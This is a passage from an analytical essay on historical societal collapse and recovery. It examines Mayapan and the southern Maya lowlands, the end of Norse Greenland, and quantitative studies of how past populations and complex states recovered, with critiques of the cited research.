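Mayapan lasted about three centuries. *Drought-Induced Civil Conflict Among the Ancient Maya* (Kennett, Masson and colleagues, 2022) compares radiocarbon dates from the remains of 205 people buried there with climate records and with histories that the Maya wrote under Spanish rule. Dated burials peak between 1200 and 1350, then decline to very few by 1450. The climate began to dry after about 1340. A stalagmite in a cave under the main plaza stopped growing sometime between 1397 and 1427, probably because water no longer dripped onto it, and did not start again until about 1600.

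Two mass graves date from between 1360 and 1400. In one, four of the ten people had stone knives embedded in their bones. The other held the chopped and burned remains of about twenty people. Both graves contained smashed images of gods. Kennett and colleagues think the victims were prominent residents killed by a rival faction.

A third grave, beside the steps of the main temple, held the skulls and limbs of nine people, seven of them children. Six of them have nearly identical radiocarbon dates, which point to a single massacre between 1440 and 1460. DNA suggests that the victims were related through their mothers. This evidence fits the written histories unusually well. According to them, the Xiu rose against the Cocom between 1441 and 1461 and killed most of the family, and the city's power ended.

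The link between drought and killing is less certain. For 183 of the skeletons, Kennett and colleagues compared deaths from internal violence with the average dryness, in two cave records, over each person's possible dates of death. Violent deaths were significantly more common in dry periods. But the people in one mass grave probably died together, so they count as one event rather than ten or twenty, and the evidence is weaker than the number of skeletons implies. The team found no significant link between rainfall and population size across the city's whole history. They found one only between 1350 and 1430, a period they singled out because the population fell most steeply then.

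The noble families were already killing each other before 1400, and the written histories describe a few calmer decades around that year, close to when the stalagmite stopped growing. The city depended on rain-fed maize and could hardly irrigate. Kennett and colleagues argue that drought ruined harvests, which made the existing rivalry worse and gave the Xiu their chance.

The aftermath suggests that politics mattered at least as much as rain. The leading families went back to their home districts, and by the time Europeans arrived in the early 1500s, the peninsula had fifteen states. Some had a king and a ranked nobility, while others were looser groupings. They fought each other but show little sign of civil war. Coastal towns prospered, and large canoes carried salt, cacao and other goods around the peninsula. Drought eased little in northern Yucatán in the century after Mayapan fell,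 so these smaller states managed in much the same climate in which the larger one had broken up. When one district's harvest failed, its people could buy food from another.

No new regional capital had appeared by the time the Spanish came, about sixty years after the massacre. This is weak evidence that none would have appeared later, because Mayapan had taken about a century to replace Chichén Itzá.

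### Why the south stayed empty

The central lowlands did not follow this cycle. Outside the lake district, archaeologists have found no Postclassic settlement with substantial new buildings and no sign that people farmed the old terraces and wetland fields on a large scale again. When Hernán Cortés crossed the region in the 1520s, his men struggled through overgrown trails and found few villages to feed them until they reached the lakes. *Archaeological landscape, settlement dynamics, and sociopolitical organization in the Chactún area* (2022) describes the landscape around Chactún, a large Classic city in Campeche that archaeologists located only in 2013, as "practically undisturbed" since the collapse.

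Ruined land cannot explain why so few people returned. Lake sediments from the Petén show that forest and soil recovered within about 280 years of people leaving, well before the Spanish arrived. The region also has deeper soils, more rain and a longer growing season than the north, and hurricanes hit it less often. By these measures it should have attracted farmers.

The best-known explanation is economic. Turner and Sabloff, in *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands* (2012), argue that the Maya had altered the land so heavily that it needed constant and demanding upkeep. As the climate dried and trade moved from overland routes to the sea, people chose to live elsewhere on the peninsula instead of maintaining the land. They conclude that the environment largely recovered but "the population never recovered".

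High upkeep is a good reason to leave a crowded landscape but a weaker reason to stay away once it has emptied. A hundred people per square kilometre may need terraces and large reservoirs, whereas people living at a tenth of that density can clear a patch of rested forest, farm it for a few years and move on. The work of restarting the water systems could therefore explain why nobody refounded Tikal, but not why so few villages grew up in the forest around it.

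The labour needed to build new houses was not prohibitive either. Based on the archaeologist Elliot Abrams's figures for the labour in Maya buildings, housing 25 people per square kilometre across the central lowlands would take about 126 million days of work, or some 427 days for each family of five. Two adults who each worked twenty days a year would finish in under eleven years, and families who stayed in the north also had to build and repair their homes. The estimate leaves out reservoirs, terraces and forest clearing, so the total work would be greater.

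Trade is the second part of the explanation. Moving heavy goods by canoe takes much less labor than carrying them on foot, and the Postclassic economy depended on bulk goods such as salt, cotton and cacao. The coast had the ports and the saltworks, and the interior had few navigable rivers. It is harder to tell whether trade shifted to the sea before the inland cities declined, because merchants would also have stopped crossing the interior once their customers there had gone. Golitko and colleagues, who traced the movement of obsidian, concluded that the shift began first. Even so, lost trade would have mattered less to a family that grew its own maize than to a merchant or a would-be king.

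Demarest (2013), in *The Collapse of the Classic Maya Kingdoms of the Southwestern Petén*, puts more weight on politics. The Classic states centred on a "holy lord", who held power through ritual, monuments and gifts of jade and feathers to other nobles. Elsewhere in Mesoamerica, councils, merchants and warrior groups shared power, and states relied on long-distance trade in everyday goods. Demarest argues that the Classic states could not compete with these newer states, and that the Petén's fragile soils were poorly suited to growing a surplus for export.

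Cancuén, a river port in the far south, complicates this explanation. In the late 700s it traded with distant regions, and its king seems to have shared power with a large group of nobles. Attackers destroyed it around 800 and killed the king, the queen and more than thirty nobles. Demarest attributes its failure to the same underlying weaknesses that its neighbours had. But if Cancuén had adopted much of the new system and still fell to its enemies, an outdated form of government was not the only obstacle. The argument from soils is also doubtful for the central lowlands, because prosperous states grew up on the thinner soils of the north.

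Demarest describes an earlier crisis in many parts of the lowlands, between about 100 and 250, when clearing and erosion may have reduced the population. By the sixth century most of these areas had recovered, with farming methods that protected the soil better. People had therefore resettled the same kind of land before, with the same deep groundwater. The difference after 1000 was that people looking for a better place to live could move to busy coasts and trading states elsewhere in Mesoamerica.

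Northerners also had little reason to leave. The north had at most about 800,000 people in the last centuries before the Spanish arrived, or some 15 per square kilometre, so land was probably not desperately short. The Itza did move south, in the 1200s or 1400s, after losing out in conflicts in the north. They built their capital on an island in Lake Petén Itzá, where there was water all year, and stayed independent there until 1697. Their move supports this explanation because it shows that the south was habitable and that people went there when they were driven out of the north.

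These explanations all concern migration, and none deals properly with the people who were already there. J. Eric Thompson, a historian of the Maya, used a Spanish account to estimate a density of two people per square kilometre in the north-east of the region. A population growing at half a percent a year would multiply more than fivefold between 1200 and 1540. Either the people who remained barely grew in number, or their children kept leaving. Wars between the small lake communities may have been part of the reason, since people there gathered at a few sites for safety, but there is too little evidence to say more.

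Good land and good rain were not enough to bring about a recovery. Better options elsewhere and the absence of permanent water away from the lakes seem to me to best explain the lack of newcomers. The work of upkeep and the loss of trade then explain why no large city returned.

### Did the Maya collapse?

By about 1500, the two regions looked very different:

| Measure | Northern lowlands | Central and southern lowlands |
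|---|---|---|
| Population | Partial recovery, to at most about 800,000 | Mostly below 10 people per square kilometre |
| States | A regional capital from about 1150 to 1450, then fifteen smaller states | A few small states, mainly around the Petén lakes |
| Cities | Mayapan, then prosperous towns | Nobody rebuilt the great Classic cities |
| Farming | Continued | Continued in a few areas, without the large terrace systems |
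| Mayan languages | Continued | Continued among those who remained |
| Holy lords | Did not return | Did not return |
| Dated stone records of kings' lives | Did not return | Did not return |

Some parts of the lost institutions survived. The Maya stopped carving long royal histories in stone, but they kept counting time in k'atuns, periods of about twenty years. Rice (2013), in *Time, Memory, and Resilience among the Maya*, treats this count and some of the old symbols of royal authority as continuous from the Classic period onwards. Colonial-era Maya writers could still use the count to place the massacre at Mayapan in the correct k'atun.

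Not every loss was a misfortune. *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods* describes Postclassic centres as governed more collectively than Classic ones, and farmers may not have missed giving tribute for a holy lord's temples. Sharing power did not bring peace, though, and rival nobles at Mayapan killed most of the Cocom family.

Some archaeologists and journalists therefore say that the Maya never collapsed. Masson tells Learn that everything people say ended in the collapse "you see reborn" in Postclassic society. Elizabeth Paris, an archaeologist who has worked at Mayapan, thinks people probably also moved to the countryside when Tikal and Calakmul fell, and says of such episodes, "It's not a community-wide devastation". The revisionists are right that the Maya did not vanish, and their account describes the north fairly well. It also corrects a popular story that hardly mentions living Maya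 people. However, Alexander notes in *Maya Collapse or Resilience?* that recent writers have promoted resilience as a "new brand for the political present". Presenting Maya history this way can hide as much as the stereotype it replaces.

The central lowlands lost millions of people. Tulane University reported a lidar-based estimate of at least 9.5 million people at the peak. At fewer than 10 people per square kilometre, the same area would later have held fewer than 950,000. The whole population of the north in the late Postclassic, including the descendants of people who had always lived there, would make up less than a tenth of the difference. Others went to the coasts and the highlands, for which there are no good counts. But migration can hardly account for most of the decline, so early deaths and fewer births must account for the rest.

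The peak may have been much lower than the usual estimates. The archaeologist David Webster suggests that about a million people lived in a region of 150,000 square kilometres, or roughly seven per square kilometre. That figure is hard to reconcile with the terraces, reservoirs and house mounds that lidar keeps revealing, which probably required at least 50 people per square kilometre. A fall from 50 to below 10 is a loss of more than 80 percent, which meets the threshold Cumming and Peterson recommend for a collapse. Even a fall from Webster's seven to Thompson's two would be a loss of about 70 percent.

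The south therefore collapsed both politically and demographically, but Maya civilisation as a whole survived. A survivor's grandchildren might have done well in a northern port, speaking a Mayan language and growing the same crops, with no reason to return to where their family came from.

About 8 million Maya are alive today, according to Live Science's *Maya civilization had 16 million people at peak, new study finds*. Many live in the highlands of Guatemala, outside the region that emptied. In Telchaquillo, the town beside the ruins of Mayapan, people still speak a Mayan language. Much of the central lowlands is still thinly settled, more than a thousand years after people began to leave.

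## Norse Greenland: a settlement that ended

Of the three famous cases, Norse Greenland has the most complete ending. No Norse community survived there, whereas Maya families still live beside the ruins of Mayapan. Settlers from Iceland founded farms in Greenland in the 980s, and by about 1450 the farms were empty. When the missionary Hans Egede sailed from Norway in 1721 to convert the Norse Greenlanders to Protestantism, he found only Inuit hunters and ruined stone churches. Nobody knows how many of the last Norse inhabitants died in Greenland and how many sailed away.

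### Farmers who lived on seals and sold ivory

According to the Icelandic sagas, which were written centuries later and are unreliable, Erik the Red led the first ships to Greenland around 985. The settlers chose two areas on the west coast, where long fjords shelter good grass. Dugmore, Keller and colleagues count about 400 farms in the Eastern Settlement, near the island's southern tip, and about 80 in the Western Settlement, about 500 kilometres further up the coast (*Norse Greenland settlement and limits to adaptation*). By 1300 this small society had a bishop or his steward, law courts, a monastery, a nunnery, and churches with imported bells and stained glass.

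Estimates of the peak population vary. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* (Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues, 2018) reports 1,400 to 2,200 people around 1300, based on 300 to 500 settlers and growth of 0.62 percent a year. But at that rate, that many settlers in 985 would have become about 2,100 to 3,500 people by 1300, so a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 seems reasonable.

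The Norse kept cattle, sheep and goats and grew hardly any grain, and farming alone could not feed them. *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities and conjunctures in Norse Greenland* (Dugmore, McGovern and colleagues) describes a simulation that estimates a farm's milk and meat from the size of its barns and byres, and its household's needs from the floor area of its hall. In every realistic version, the farm produces too little food. People made up the difference with caribou, seabirds and above all harp and hooded seals, which pass along the coast in their millions each spring, when winter stores were running low. Rubbish heaps many hours' walk from the sea contain as large a share of seal bones as those on the shore, so people probably hunted together and shared the meat with farms inland.

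The Norse needed something to sell in exchange for iron, timber and church goods. Most summers, crews took six-oared boats to Disko Bay, 800 kilometres or more to the north, to hunt walrus for their tusks. The journey took 15 to 27 days. *The Lost Norse* (Kintisch 2016) reports that a parcel of 802 kilograms of Greenland tusks was worth about 780 cows in 1327. Some researchers now think that ivory, more than farmland, drew the Norse to Greenland, but the Smithsonian archaeologist William Fitzhugh doubts that there was ever enough ivory to support the colony. Even if ivory paid for only a small part of what people used, it may have been essential, because without iron and timber the hunters would eventually have had no boats.

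### Diamond's account and the evidence against it

Diamond's *Collapse* holds the Norse largely responsible for their own end. In Kintisch's summary of this account, they caused erosion by felling trees, farming and cutting turf, spent their wealth on churches with costly bronze bells, and "refused to learn" from the Inuit, who hunted seals and fished all year round. At a few sites in the Western Settlement, excavators found dog bones with cut marks and the remains of corpse-eating insects. Diamond took these as signs that people had eaten their pets and that too few survived to bury the dead.

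Specialists once said much the same. In the 1980s Thomas McGovern, an archaeologist who began working in Greenland in 1976, blamed "fatal Norse conservatism in the face of fluctuating resources". He later changed his mind, partly because of new evidence about what the settlers ate.

That evidence comes from human bones. Sea animals and land animals have different ratios of carbon and nitrogen isotopes, and the difference passes into the bones of people who eat them. Skeletons from Norse graveyards indicate that seafood rose from about 40 percent of the diet in the eleventh century to about 80 percent in the last phase of settlement. Seal bones also become more common in the rubbish heaps over the same period. Diamond knew that seals made up 60 to 80 percent of the bones at small farms, but believed that only poorer people ate them. He was partly right, since people on large farms kept eating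 beef and other livestock as the climate cooled, while those on small farms turned to seal and caribou. Still, the Norse did adapt, since they doubled the share of seafood in their diet.

The case that ruined land ended the settlement is weak. Jackson and colleagues found that farming did speed up erosion, but only in some places and with little effect on the hayfields. Pollen and soil studies suggest that farmers let fields and woodland recover after use, and kept pastures productive with manure and irrigation ditches. Iceland's history is even harder to reconcile with the ecocide account. Iceland has probably lost some 20,000 square kilometres of soil cover since the Norse arrived, yet its society survived, and its livestock numbers peaked in modern times, when the accumulated soil loss was also greatest. If erosion had determined which Norse colony failed, we would expect Iceland to have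 failed first.

The Norse seem to have managed wild animals carefully too. Caribou make up a steady 2 to 5 percent of the bones at farms in the Eastern Settlement. Inuit hunters wiped out the caribou in the same region in the early nineteenth century.

Church building is also hard to blame for the settlement's end. Dugmore and colleagues date the large churches to between 1150 and 1300 and find no new ones after that, although Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that some building continued in the fourteenth century. Either way, most of the work came before the worst of the cooling, and the Eastern Settlement lasted roughly another 150 years.

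Diamond's claim about the Inuit is better supported. The Thule Inuit, ancestors of today's Greenlanders, had spread south to the outer fjords of the Norse areas by the fourteenth century. In winter they caught ringed seals at breathing holes in the ice. Norse rubbish heaps contain few ringed seals and no harpoons. Diamond's critics accept this and dispute only the reason. Inuit children learned to hunt over many years, starting with miniature harpoons and kayaks, and a Norse adult could not have learned the skill by trading for the equipment. There is also no genetic sign that the two peoples intermarried to any extent.

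Dugmore and colleagues add a social reason why the Norse did not take up hunting alone on the ice. A man who did so could feed only his own household, whereas everyone depended on the boats going out together in spring and on the hunters sharing the catch. If enough people had hunted alone, the shared hunt might have broken down. This is plausible, but it is fairly close to Diamond's view, because it still means that Norse values kept people from adopting a method that might have saved them. The main difference is that those values had helped them survive until then.

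### How a successful adaptation created a new danger

Greenland's climate cooled from the mid-thirteenth century, after a series of volcanic eruptions that culminated in the eruption of Samalas, in Indonesia, in 1257. Shorter summers produced less hay, and animals needed more of it to last the longer winters. A farmer who slaughtered much of his stock to get through a bad spell needed three to five years to rebuild the herd. After several bad years close together, a small farm could have too few animals left to breed. The obvious way to replace the lost food was to catch more seals, because the migrating herds were far too large for the Norse to deplete.

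Dugmore and colleagues argue that relying on seals worked for well over a century but left people more exposed to other dangers. Suppose a district at first gets 60 percent of its food from farms and 40 percent from seals. It loses 30 percent of its food in a cold summer that halves farm output, and 20 percent in a stormy spring that halves the seal catch. Later it gets 20 percent from farms and 80 percent from seals. It now loses only 10 percent in the same cold summer, but 40 percent in the same stormy spring. Relying on seals helps as long as cold summers are the main threat and the sea stays calm.

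A failed seal hunt was also harder to make up for than a poor harvest. The herds came past only once a year, when people had little food left. In the Eastern Settlement, drift ice had reduced the number of local harbour seals, which might have replaced the missing catch. Without grain or dried fish, nobody could store several years' worth of food.

The hunt risked lives as well as the food supply. It took place offshore, far from the farms at the heads of the fjords, and probably needed most of the boats and fit adults at the same time, so one bad storm could drown a large part of the workforce. The survivors would still have had to cut hay that summer while other crews left for the walrus grounds.

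Other sensible responses to the cold had similar drawbacks. From the thirteenth century, people gave up many farms in the uplands and outer fjords and settled closer to the large estates. They gained better hayfields and nearer neighbours to work with, but Jackson and colleagues point out that they were also further from the seals. Farmers spread more manure to improve their harvests, but in cold soil the added organic matter holds water that freezes in winter, which delays the spring thaw and shortens the growing season.

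Nelson, Ingram and colleagues (2016), in *Climate challenges, vulnerabilities, and food security*, tried to measure how this exposure grew. They scored eight sources of vulnerability to food shortage just before each of three climate shocks, from 1 for no contribution to 4 for a large one:

| Source of vulnerability | Before the extreme cold of 1257 | Before the colder, icier climate from about 1310 | Before the storms and cold from about 1421 |
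|---|---|---|---|
| Too little food overall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow range of foods | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Depleted food sources | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Few outside connections | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Poor storage | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Difficulty moving away | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Unequal access to food and land | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Physical barriers to food sources | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 22 |

The amount of food available was not a problem before any of the shocks. Isolation and dependence on a few foods increased the most. Iceland scored 12 and 13 before the first two shocks. Its people often went hungry, but the shortages never became extreme for the whole population.

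These scores fit the argument well, but they are not a strong test of it, because the specialists who assigned them, including Dugmore and McGovern, knew how each case had ended. Nelson and colleagues record no food shortage after the shock of about 1310, whereas Dugmore and colleagues think the Western Settlement probably failed later that century because food ran out at the end of winter. If Dugmore and colleagues are right, turning to seals did not save everyone even when it was working best.

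### Cold, drought, rising seas and lost trade

The Western Settlement, which probably never had more than 800 people, ended first, between about 1350 and 1400. In the mid-fourteenth century the Norwegian priest Ívar Bárðarson reported that the *Skrælings*, the Norse name for the Inuit, had "desolated" it. Icelandic annals record an attack in 1379 that killed 18 men, which could have been 5 percent of the active hunters in so small a society. However, some historians doubt that the attack took place in Greenland, and archaeologists have found little evidence of fighting between the two peoples. Cold is a likelier cause, because this settlement lay further north and its upland farms could withstand less of a drop in temperature. If the settlement ended by 1350, lost trade cannot explain its end, since ships still came regularly from Norway until the 1370s.

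The Eastern Settlement lasted through about two centuries of cooling, so cold alone does not explain its end. Scientific American's *Climate Change Linked to Social Collapses in Greenland Since 800 B.C.* describes a climate record from algal fats that supports a large role for climate. In 2022, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst used lake sediments to argue that drought did more harm than cold. Drought and cold are hard to tell apart by their effects, because both reduce the hay harvest and make people rely more on food from the sea.

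Local sea level also rose. As the Greenland ice sheet grew, its gravity drew in seawater and its weight pressed down the surrounding land. Marisa Borreggine and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the rise may have been up to 3.3 metres. The water covered low-lying pasture and boathouses, but it rose over centuries, so it explains a slow loss of good farmland better than it explains when the settlement ended.

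Storms fit that date better. Sea salt blown inland and trapped in the ice sheet shows that the North Atlantic became stormier after about 1425, when the Norse were getting most of their food by boat. But archaeologists know the end date only to within a few decades, so the settlement may already have been emptying when the storms got worse.

Dugmore, Keller and McGovern, in *Norse Greenland Settlement*, argue that changes in trade, more than climate, could have doomed the colony. Elephant ivory and Russian walrus tusks reached Europe in growing quantities, while religious art used less ivory, and hemp ropes may have replaced walrus-hide ones. Plague killed between a third and a half of Norway's people and wrecked its economy. In 1397 Norway joined a union dominated by Denmark, whose rulers had little interest in Greenland. The German merchants who came to control much of the North Atlantic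 trade wanted large cargoes of fish, which Icelanders could supply. Greenlanders could not easily do so, because sea ice hindered winter fishing and they had no labour to spare in summer.

The last written record of Norse life in Greenland describes a wedding at Hvalsey church in 1408, and the last known voyage to Norway was around 1420. Greenland had no timber suitable for building large ships, so the Norse there could not maintain contact with Norway on their own. Some were already making axe-heads and belt buckles from whalebone and walrus ivory as iron became scarce. Less timber and iron would also have made it harder to repair the boats they needed for sealing.

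Cooling probably explains why the Norse came to depend on the seal hunt, and storms and isolation best explain why the Eastern Settlement failed in the fifteenth century rather than the fourteenth. The case for this combined explanation is reasonable, but the main studies behind it are less independent of one another than they look, because Dugmore and McGovern co-wrote nearly all of them.

The evidence for a self-inflicted shock is weaker here than in the other two cases. The Norse did not cause the cooling, the plague or the fall in ivory prices. They may have over-hunted the walrus, as settlers in Iceland seem to have done, but that would have been only one of several shocks. Their greater reliance on seals resembles the Maya use of reservoirs. Both methods worked against a familiar danger for generations, but left people dependent on something that could fail all at once.

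### Did the last Greenlanders leave or die?

The ruins of the Eastern Settlement offer little support for Diamond's 2008 claim that every one of the Norse "ended up dead". Archaeologists have found no sign of a violent end there, and when farmhouses collapsed, people still living nearby took the wood. Fitzhugh suggests that "a constant emigration" to Iceland and Europe emptied the settlement peacefully. The salvaged wood is good evidence of a slow decline, but it doesn't show whether people left or died, because a community that was dying out would also have reused its neighbours' timber.

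If births and deaths had balanced, an average of 20 departures a year would have emptied a settlement of 2,000 in a century. Ships could have carried that many people while they still came every year or two. But if 1,000 people remained in 1400 and the last ship left in 1420, an average of 50 would have had to leave every year, when hardly any ships were coming. So either most people had left before 1400, or ships came that nobody recorded, or many people died in Greenland. Unrecorded voyages are possible, because English ships were increasingly active in the North Atlantic from the early 1400s.

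Emigrants had somewhere to go. Plague reached Iceland in 1402 and killed about half of its people within two years. Iceland had had 10 to 15 times as many people as Greenland, so the deaths left room for several times Greenland's population. Norway had deserted farms too. The archaeologist Jette Arneborg thinks both countries would have welcomed newcomers. The plagues that freed this land also helped to end the voyages to Greenland.

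Emigration could have made life much harder for those who stayed. Suppose a district has 400 people, 80 of whom are fit to row and hunt, and the spring seal drive needs ten boats with six rowers each. If 25 rowers leave with 25 other people, the district loses an eighth of its population, but the remaining 55 rowers can crew only nine boats and the drive cannot go ahead. Dugmore and colleagues believe there was a real threshold of this kind, although they do not give a number. Leaving could be a sensible choice for a family and still bring the others closer to hunger.

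### Whether an orderly departure is a collapse

Norse Greenland lost its whole population, its courts and its church, and no Norse farmers came back to rebuild them. The loss was large enough to count as a collapse by any measure of size, but its speed is less certain. The archaeologist Christian Koch Madsen dated the ruins of many farms and found that people began abandoning the outlying ones around 1250, some 200 years before the end. Counted from then, the decline took far longer than the few decades Tainter allows or the single generation Cumming and Peterson require. The final stage may have been quick, especially if the seal hunt failed.

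Steel and colleagues propose that a collapse means people can no longer meet their basic needs. By that definition, whether Norse Greenland collapsed depends on facts nobody has. A family that moved to an empty farm in Iceland in 1400 lost its home but may well have eaten better afterwards. A few elderly people still in Greenland in 1440, with no one to crew a boat, could have starved. Both may have happened, and both would have left much the same ruins.

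Mass emigration can prevent hunger and still end a society, as it did in the Mimbres region of what is now New Mexico. About three quarters of the population moved away during a long drought that began in 1127. Nelson and colleagues find no sign of a food shortage afterwards, because so few people were left to feed, but the region's distinctive traditions ended.

The Inuit lived through the same cold centuries and remained in Greenland after the Norse settlement ended. Dugmore and colleagues suggest that mobility helped the Inuit more than their harpoons did. Inuit families could follow the animals when they moved, whereas the Norse had to return to their barns and hayfields. Iceland, meanwhile, recovered from plague, famine and volcanic eruptions.

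Leaving Greenland depended on people elsewhere. Someone had to send a ship on a voyage that no longer made money, and another country had to have land to spare. People could leave only while ships still came, and those with money or relatives abroad probably had the best chance of a place on board. Anyone who reached Iceland or Norway joined a society that had suffered badly from plague but still had working farms, churches and markets.

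## How fast past societies recovered: evidence from many cases

The Rapanui took roughly 140 years to regain the population they had at European contact. Northern Yucatán had a new regional capital within about a century of Chichén Itzá's fall, but most of the southern Maya lowlands stayed nearly empty. No Norse community ever formed again in Greenland. We can't infer what usually happens after a collapse from three cases with such different outcomes. Larger samples of regional populations and of states are better evidence, although they have selection problems too.

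### Dramatic cases and surviving witnesses

Writers chose the famous cases largely because they are dramatic. A farming district that loses a fifth of its people in a drought and regains them within a generation leaves no ruined city, and few authors write about it. Lists of famous collapses therefore include too many deep and lasting ones. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, makes a similar complaint in Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*. He objects that earlier writers relied on "cherry-picked" cases, often islands or isolated communities that have little in common with the modern world. Isolation matters a good deal for recovery, because Rapa Nui and Greenland, unlike most farming societies, had no close neighbours to send food or settlers.

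A larger sample doesn't remove survivorship bias, because we can only study a past that left somebody to study it. If a hundred planets suffered the same kind of disaster and it killed everyone on fifty of them, historians on the other fifty would find no extinction in their records. If it killed everyone on only one, historians on the other 99 would also find none. The survivors therefore couldn't tell from their records whether the risk had been 50 percent or 1 percent.

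This bias is much weaker for regional disasters, because outsiders can record them. Hans Egede could report that the Norse were gone, and archaeologists can excavate the Polynesian islands that settlers abandoned. History therefore offers evidence on how regions recover and how often they fail to, but hardly any on how often a worldwide disaster would leave survivors. Some writers have estimated how long humanity will last from how long it has lasted so far. According to *Theories and Models*, a book chapter on predicting collapse, their estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

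### 154 population downturns

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of how populations recovered. Its authors reanalysed summed radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, including the Yukon, Greece, Korea and the Caribbean, spanning 30,000 years. For each region, they fitted an exponential growth curve and ran a thousand simulations of the dates that such growth would have left. They counted a downturn whenever the observed curve stayed below the range covering 90 percent of the simulations for more than ten years. They found 154 downturns, with a median of 8.5 per region.

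By this definition, a downturn is a shortfall against expected growth. A population that stops growing for three centuries can be in a downturn without shrinking, because the fitted curve keeps rising. The team also left out regions where earlier researchers had found no downturns, so the sample can be used to study what followed a fall in population but not to estimate how often populations fell.

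The downturns varied greatly in length, with a median of 98 years:

| Length of downturn | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 years | 47 | 31% |
| 50 to 100 years | 30 | 19% |
| 100 to 500 years | 48 | 31% |
| More than 500 years | 29 | 19% |

The slowest began in the Near East about 8,200 years ago and took 2,070 years just to reach its lowest point.

The median length of a downturn understates the typical time to full recovery, because 86 percent of the downturns ended with the curve still below its starting level. A downturn ends when the curve re-enters the expected range, and in many cases another one began before the population had fully recovered. Jehn (2024) writes in *How long until recovery after collapse?* that most of these declines took 100 to 500 years to recover from, but fewer than a third of the downturns lasted that long.

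Riris and colleagues measure how far each population had recovered with a resilience score. If A is the fall from the start of the downturn to its lowest point, and B is the gap between the start and the end, then

resilience = 2A/(A + B) − 1.

The score runs from 0, when a population regains nothing (B = A), to 1, when it regains everything (B = 0). The median score is 0.64, which means that B is about 22 percent of A. In the median case, the population had therefore regained about 78 percent of its losses by the end of the downturn. Most of the falls were also moderate, since only a third cut the curve by more than half.

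These figures probably miss the fastest recoveries. Radiocarbon dates are often uncertain by decades or more, and the team merged dates from the same site that lay within 50 years of each other. If a plague killed a third of a region's people and their numbers returned within forty years, the curve might hardly move. When researchers tested the method on the known history of the Basin of Mexico, it had trouble even with much larger events. The median could therefore be shorter than 98 years if the sample included every fall in population.

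The sample provides very little evidence about self-inflicted shocks. Riris and colleagues found no clear cause for 65 of the downturns. They attributed 48 to the environment, 33 to a mixture of environment and culture, and only eight to culture alone. Recovery did not differ significantly between these groups, but eight cases are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

### Did people learn from earlier crises?

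Populations that experienced downturns more often suffered smaller falls and recovered better, and this finding attracted the most attention. "Over time, you will suffer less, essentially," Riris told The New York Times (2024). He speculated that people learned how to survive during a downturn and passed on the knowledge. In the paper, the team suggests that crises led people to invest in infrastructure and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge of the land.

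Some of the Maya evidence fits this idea. After the crisis of about 100 to 250, farmers in many parts of the lowlands adopted methods that protected the soil better. But adaptations to small crises can also make a large one worse, as the reservoirs did in the model of Tikal.

The statistical evidence for learning is weaker than it looks because of how the study measures frequency. The published formula divides a downturn's place in the regional sequence by the length of that downturn. A region's tenth downturn therefore scores 200 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years and 20 if it lasts 500, although the population had already been through nine downturns in both cases. The South African Cape had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, an ordinary frequency of 1.7 per thousand years. Its reported median is 2.41 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 11 per thousand years if the logarithm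 is natural and about 257 if it is base ten.

A measure like this will link frequency to small losses even if nobody learns anything. Suppose every population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year for the first half of a downturn. It loses 12 percent in a 50-year downturn and 71 percent in a 500-year one. If each is the third downturn in its region, the short one has a frequency of 60 and the long one a frequency of 6. The population with the higher frequency loses much less only because its downturn is shorter. Riris and colleagues report a stronger link with the depth of the fall than with recovery, as we would expect if much of the effect came from the length of the downturn.

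The resilience score adds a second distortion. Suppose the curve falls from 100 to 90 and then climbs to 120. A is 10 and B is 20, so the score is −0.33, lower than for a population that never recovered. Riris and colleagues recognise that a negative score means a population has outgrown its starting level. They found 11 negative scores in Korea, central China and the Caribbean, and they describe these regions as recovering faster than normal. But their statistical model still treats the low scores as poor recovery. Korea also has the lowest frequency of downturns in the sample, so by the team's interpretation, a region that was rarely hit recovered unusually well.

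Survivorship bias could produce the same pattern. A population that dies out in an early downturn never goes through many, so the regions with many downturns will tend to be those whose people were hardy or lucky from the start. The team's model allows for differences between regions, which should remove part of this bias, but it can't remove the effect of dividing by each downturn's length.

A better test would count the downturns in the thousand years before each downturn, leave out that downturn's own length, and check whether the count still predicts a smaller loss. Until someone runs this test, learning remains a reasonable idea with little support from these data.

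Even if the effect is real, it works too slowly to be much use to anyone living through a crisis. Riris declined to draw practical advice from it, and The New York Times observed that people in a 500-year collapse would take little comfort from knowing it might otherwise have lasted 1,000 years. John Haldon, a Princeton historian who was not involved in the study, told the newspaper that the pattern may well be correct but won't "help us at present".

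### From early farming to complex states

A population can return to its old size without rebuilding its cities or government, so the recovery of complexity needs separate evidence. Most of that evidence comes from Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record features of past societies at intervals of a century. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2022) combines nine of these features, including a society's size, its levels of hierarchy and its infrastructure, into an index and uses it to estimate how long regions took to climb from a low score to a high one.

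Regions began this climb in different millennia, so Wand and Hoyer gave each one its own year zero, the century in which its score first crossed the line between typically low and typically high values. They then fitted a single S-shaped curve to all the regional histories together:

f(t) = b + a/(1 + exp(−c(t − d)))

Here b is the low plateau, a + b is the high plateau, c sets how steeply the curve rises, and d sets when it rises. The climb between the plateaus took about 2,500 years in the 23 regions of the final version. This climb is roughly the change from early farming villages to a large pre-industrial state such as Han China.

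The estimate depends on the method. In a first version, from December 2022, Wand and Hoyer used 18 regions and only the part of each region's history without a conquest or other sharp break. The result was about 800 years, or 1,200 at most. In the final version, looser thresholds for the start and end of the climb raise the figure from 2,500 to about 4,000 years. The 2,500-year estimate is therefore best read as a range of 1,000 to 4,000 years.

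Twelve regions, including all those in Oceania and Australia, never reached the high plateau. Wand and Hoyer had to drop them because they had no year zero, so the results describe only regions that did reach the plateau. Wand and Hoyer suggest that the dropped regions might have followed the same curve given enough time. That is possible, but their data cannot show it, and some places may lack the necessary crops, animals or climate.

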